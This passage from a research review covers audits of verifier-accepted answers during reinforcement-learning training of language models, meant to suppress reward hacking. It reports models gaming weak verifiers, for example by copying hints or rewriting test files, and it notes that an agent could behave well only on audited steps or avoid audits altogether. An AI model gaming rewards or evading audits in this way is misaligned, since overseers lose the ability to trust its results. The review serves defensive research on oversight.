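3. Remove the part of that change that would affect how often the verifier accepts answers, and move the parameters in the opposite direction.

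If the verifier accepts every correct answer, and its overall acceptance rate stays the same while hacks become rarer, correct answers must become more common. The third step aims for this. The researchers also made each correction at least as large as the ordinary training step, so a low audit rate did not weaken it.

Before this training, the model answered 30.5% of test prompts correctly and hacked on 39.1%. The table gives the averages from five runs after 20 rounds of training.

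| Share of accepted answers audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers while the model had almost stopped solving the task. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers preserved nearly all of the benefit of auditing all of them, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. Results varied by 2 to 5 points from run to run, so the small dip at 50% means little. The third step of the correction, which removes the effect on acceptance, mattered mainly for speed. Without it, the model learned more slowly at first but ended at least as accurate.

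Extrapolating this to 2% audits would be unjustified. The model wrote only 16 answers per round, so even if the verifier accepted 15 of them, about three-quarters of rounds would have no audit. The few hacks that audits found would each count as 50, which would make the estimated direction very noisy.

The correction also requires audits that can reach every kind of hack. In a simpler simulation, the researchers audited a fixed set of possible answers instead of a fresh random sample. Hacks remained common when the set was small and nearly disappeared when it was large. In the language-model experiment, random selection meant that any accepted answer could be audited, an advantage that a targeted rule may lose.

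### Why the two studies disagree

Random audits probably worked in the digit task and failed in LeetCode mainly because the corrections differed in strength. The digit experiment scaled up the correction to make up for missed hacks and matched it to the ordinary training step. The LeetCode runs with random audits used the same fixed penalty for each caught hack as the targeted runs, so hacking still brought more reward than honest failure. Countdown-Code offers a more direct comparison because random audits failed there with the fixed penalty but succeeded against hacking with the scaled one.

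The digit task was also easier to correct. Its one obvious hack was copying the hint, which always began with a wrong digit sequence, so a correction that made copying less likely did not penalize any correct answers. In LeetCode, nearly all the correct answers under random audits included the same test-writing habit as the hacks, and training rewarded that habit whenever the program worked.

A correction that works well in one task may fail in another. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* applied the correction from the digit experiment to Countdown-Code in a single run, and hacking rose to 65%. Without the step that protects the acceptance rate, hacking ended at 15%. The researchers had to modify the method because the original made the larger model collapse within one training step, so this wasn't a test of the original. The results suggest that preserving the verifier's acceptance rate can be a handicap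 when much of what the verifier accepts is hacking.

Both studies assume the strong verifier is always right, and neither uses a model with more than 4 billion parameters. The evidence supports random audits when the correction is strong enough and there are enough audits to keep noise low. When audits are scarcer, the evidence favours concentrating them where training would reinforce hacks most.

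### Checks on single steps

The main training studies audit whole answers. Neither *Audit Where Hacks Pay* nor *Verifier Errors in RLVR* audits random steps within an answer. No published training experiment appears to audit random steps in a longer job either, so the 20-step job with four random audits remains untested in training.

Other studies do score individual steps, but they choose them differently. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that extracts a claim for each part of the model's reasoning and checks every claim, giving more weight to the parts where the model has been doing badly. In *VeriGate* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, scores for individual steps affect training only when all the answers in a group fail. GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from such a group, because every answer has the same score. This rule can't catch a successful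 hack, because the hacked answer passes and the group's steps are then not used in training.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyses partial checking in theory, where every k-th step gets a label. It examines how much a learner can find out from those labels. It does not address gaming, although an agent that knew k could behave well on the labelled steps alone.

Single steps are also harder to check in an agent's work than in mathematics. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to steps, explains that a reviewer can often verify a line of algebra by itself but can rarely judge an agent's intermediate action that way. For example, the value of a web search depends on what it returns. This is a smaller obstacle for audits than for guidance, because an auditor can read the log afterwards and may only need to know whether a step broke a rule. An auditor can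 easily recognize a command that rewrites a test file, even without knowing whether it helped.

GRPO would also add noise to random step audits. Suppose each of 16 attempts at a 20-step job contains one bad step. A reviewer who reads four random steps of each attempt would catch about three of the 16. If those three score 0 and the other 13 score 1, the three have an advantage of about −2.0, while the other 13, which are just as bad, have +0.47. If the group included honest attempts, they would do better on average, but most violations would still be reinforced. In debate, an opponent who points to the false step removes most of this noise.

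*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) describes a training method that is closer to random stopping. It cuts off a model's reasoning at several sampled lengths and scores the answer the model would give at each. The total reward is an average over these lengths, plus a bonus when further reasoning corrects a wrong answer and minus a deduction when it makes a right answer wrong. The model therefore benefits from reaching a good answer early and keeping it. The method is meant to save computation. It scores only the answers, so a model could earn the reward with dishonest reasoning at every step.

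### Rewards seen only some of the time

Researchers studied rarely observed rewards before anyone trained language models with audits. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Krueger and colleagues consider an agent that incurs a penalty each time it observes its reward, so it has to decide when the information is worth the penalty. One of their examples is a clinical trial in which the reward is a patient's outcome and measuring it requires expensive medical tests.

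*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general model called a *monitored Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves between situations by taking actions and sees a reward after each one. In the monitored version, a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees the reward, and the agent's actions can affect the monitor. In one example, the agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but then loses reward for as long as monitoring stays on.

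This creates a learning problem that ordinary exploration doesn't solve. Many learning methods are optimistic, meaning they treat an untried option as valuable until experience shows otherwise. Suppose a small coin is nearby and a large one is further away, and the agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing the button. An optimistic agent assumes both are equally valuable, takes the nearer one and never discovers its mistake. To learn the best policy, it must first press the button, even though doing so looks like a waste.

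Sometimes no amount of exploration helps. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a case "hopeless" if, for example, the agent can never observe any rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes that when some rewards can never be observed, the agent should choose the policy that does best under the worst assumption about them. An overseer faces a similar limit when no audit can reach some type of violation, because the overseer can't tell from the training record alone whether it happened.

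The comparison with audits has two limits. Observing the hidden reward helps these agents earn it, whereas an agent that benefits from a weak verifier's mistakes may have an incentive to avoid audits. Also, an unobserved reward in these models is simply missing, while in the main audit experiments an unaudited hack receives a false reward that reinforces it.

A developer can remove that false reward by ignoring the answers nobody audited. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* tested this once in Countdown-Code, using the targeted rule to choose the audits and training only on the audited groups. Hacking fell to almost nothing, and accuracy during training was about the same as when unaudited groups were included. But the model's responses became about 50% longer, and 34% of its responses to new problems contained no answer, almost always because the model hit the length limit.

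*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) spends a fixed budget on correct labels for selected prompts and gives the rest provisional labels derived from the model's own answers. This keeps every prompt in training, but if most of the model's answers to a prompt share the same mistake, training on the provisional label may reward that mistake.
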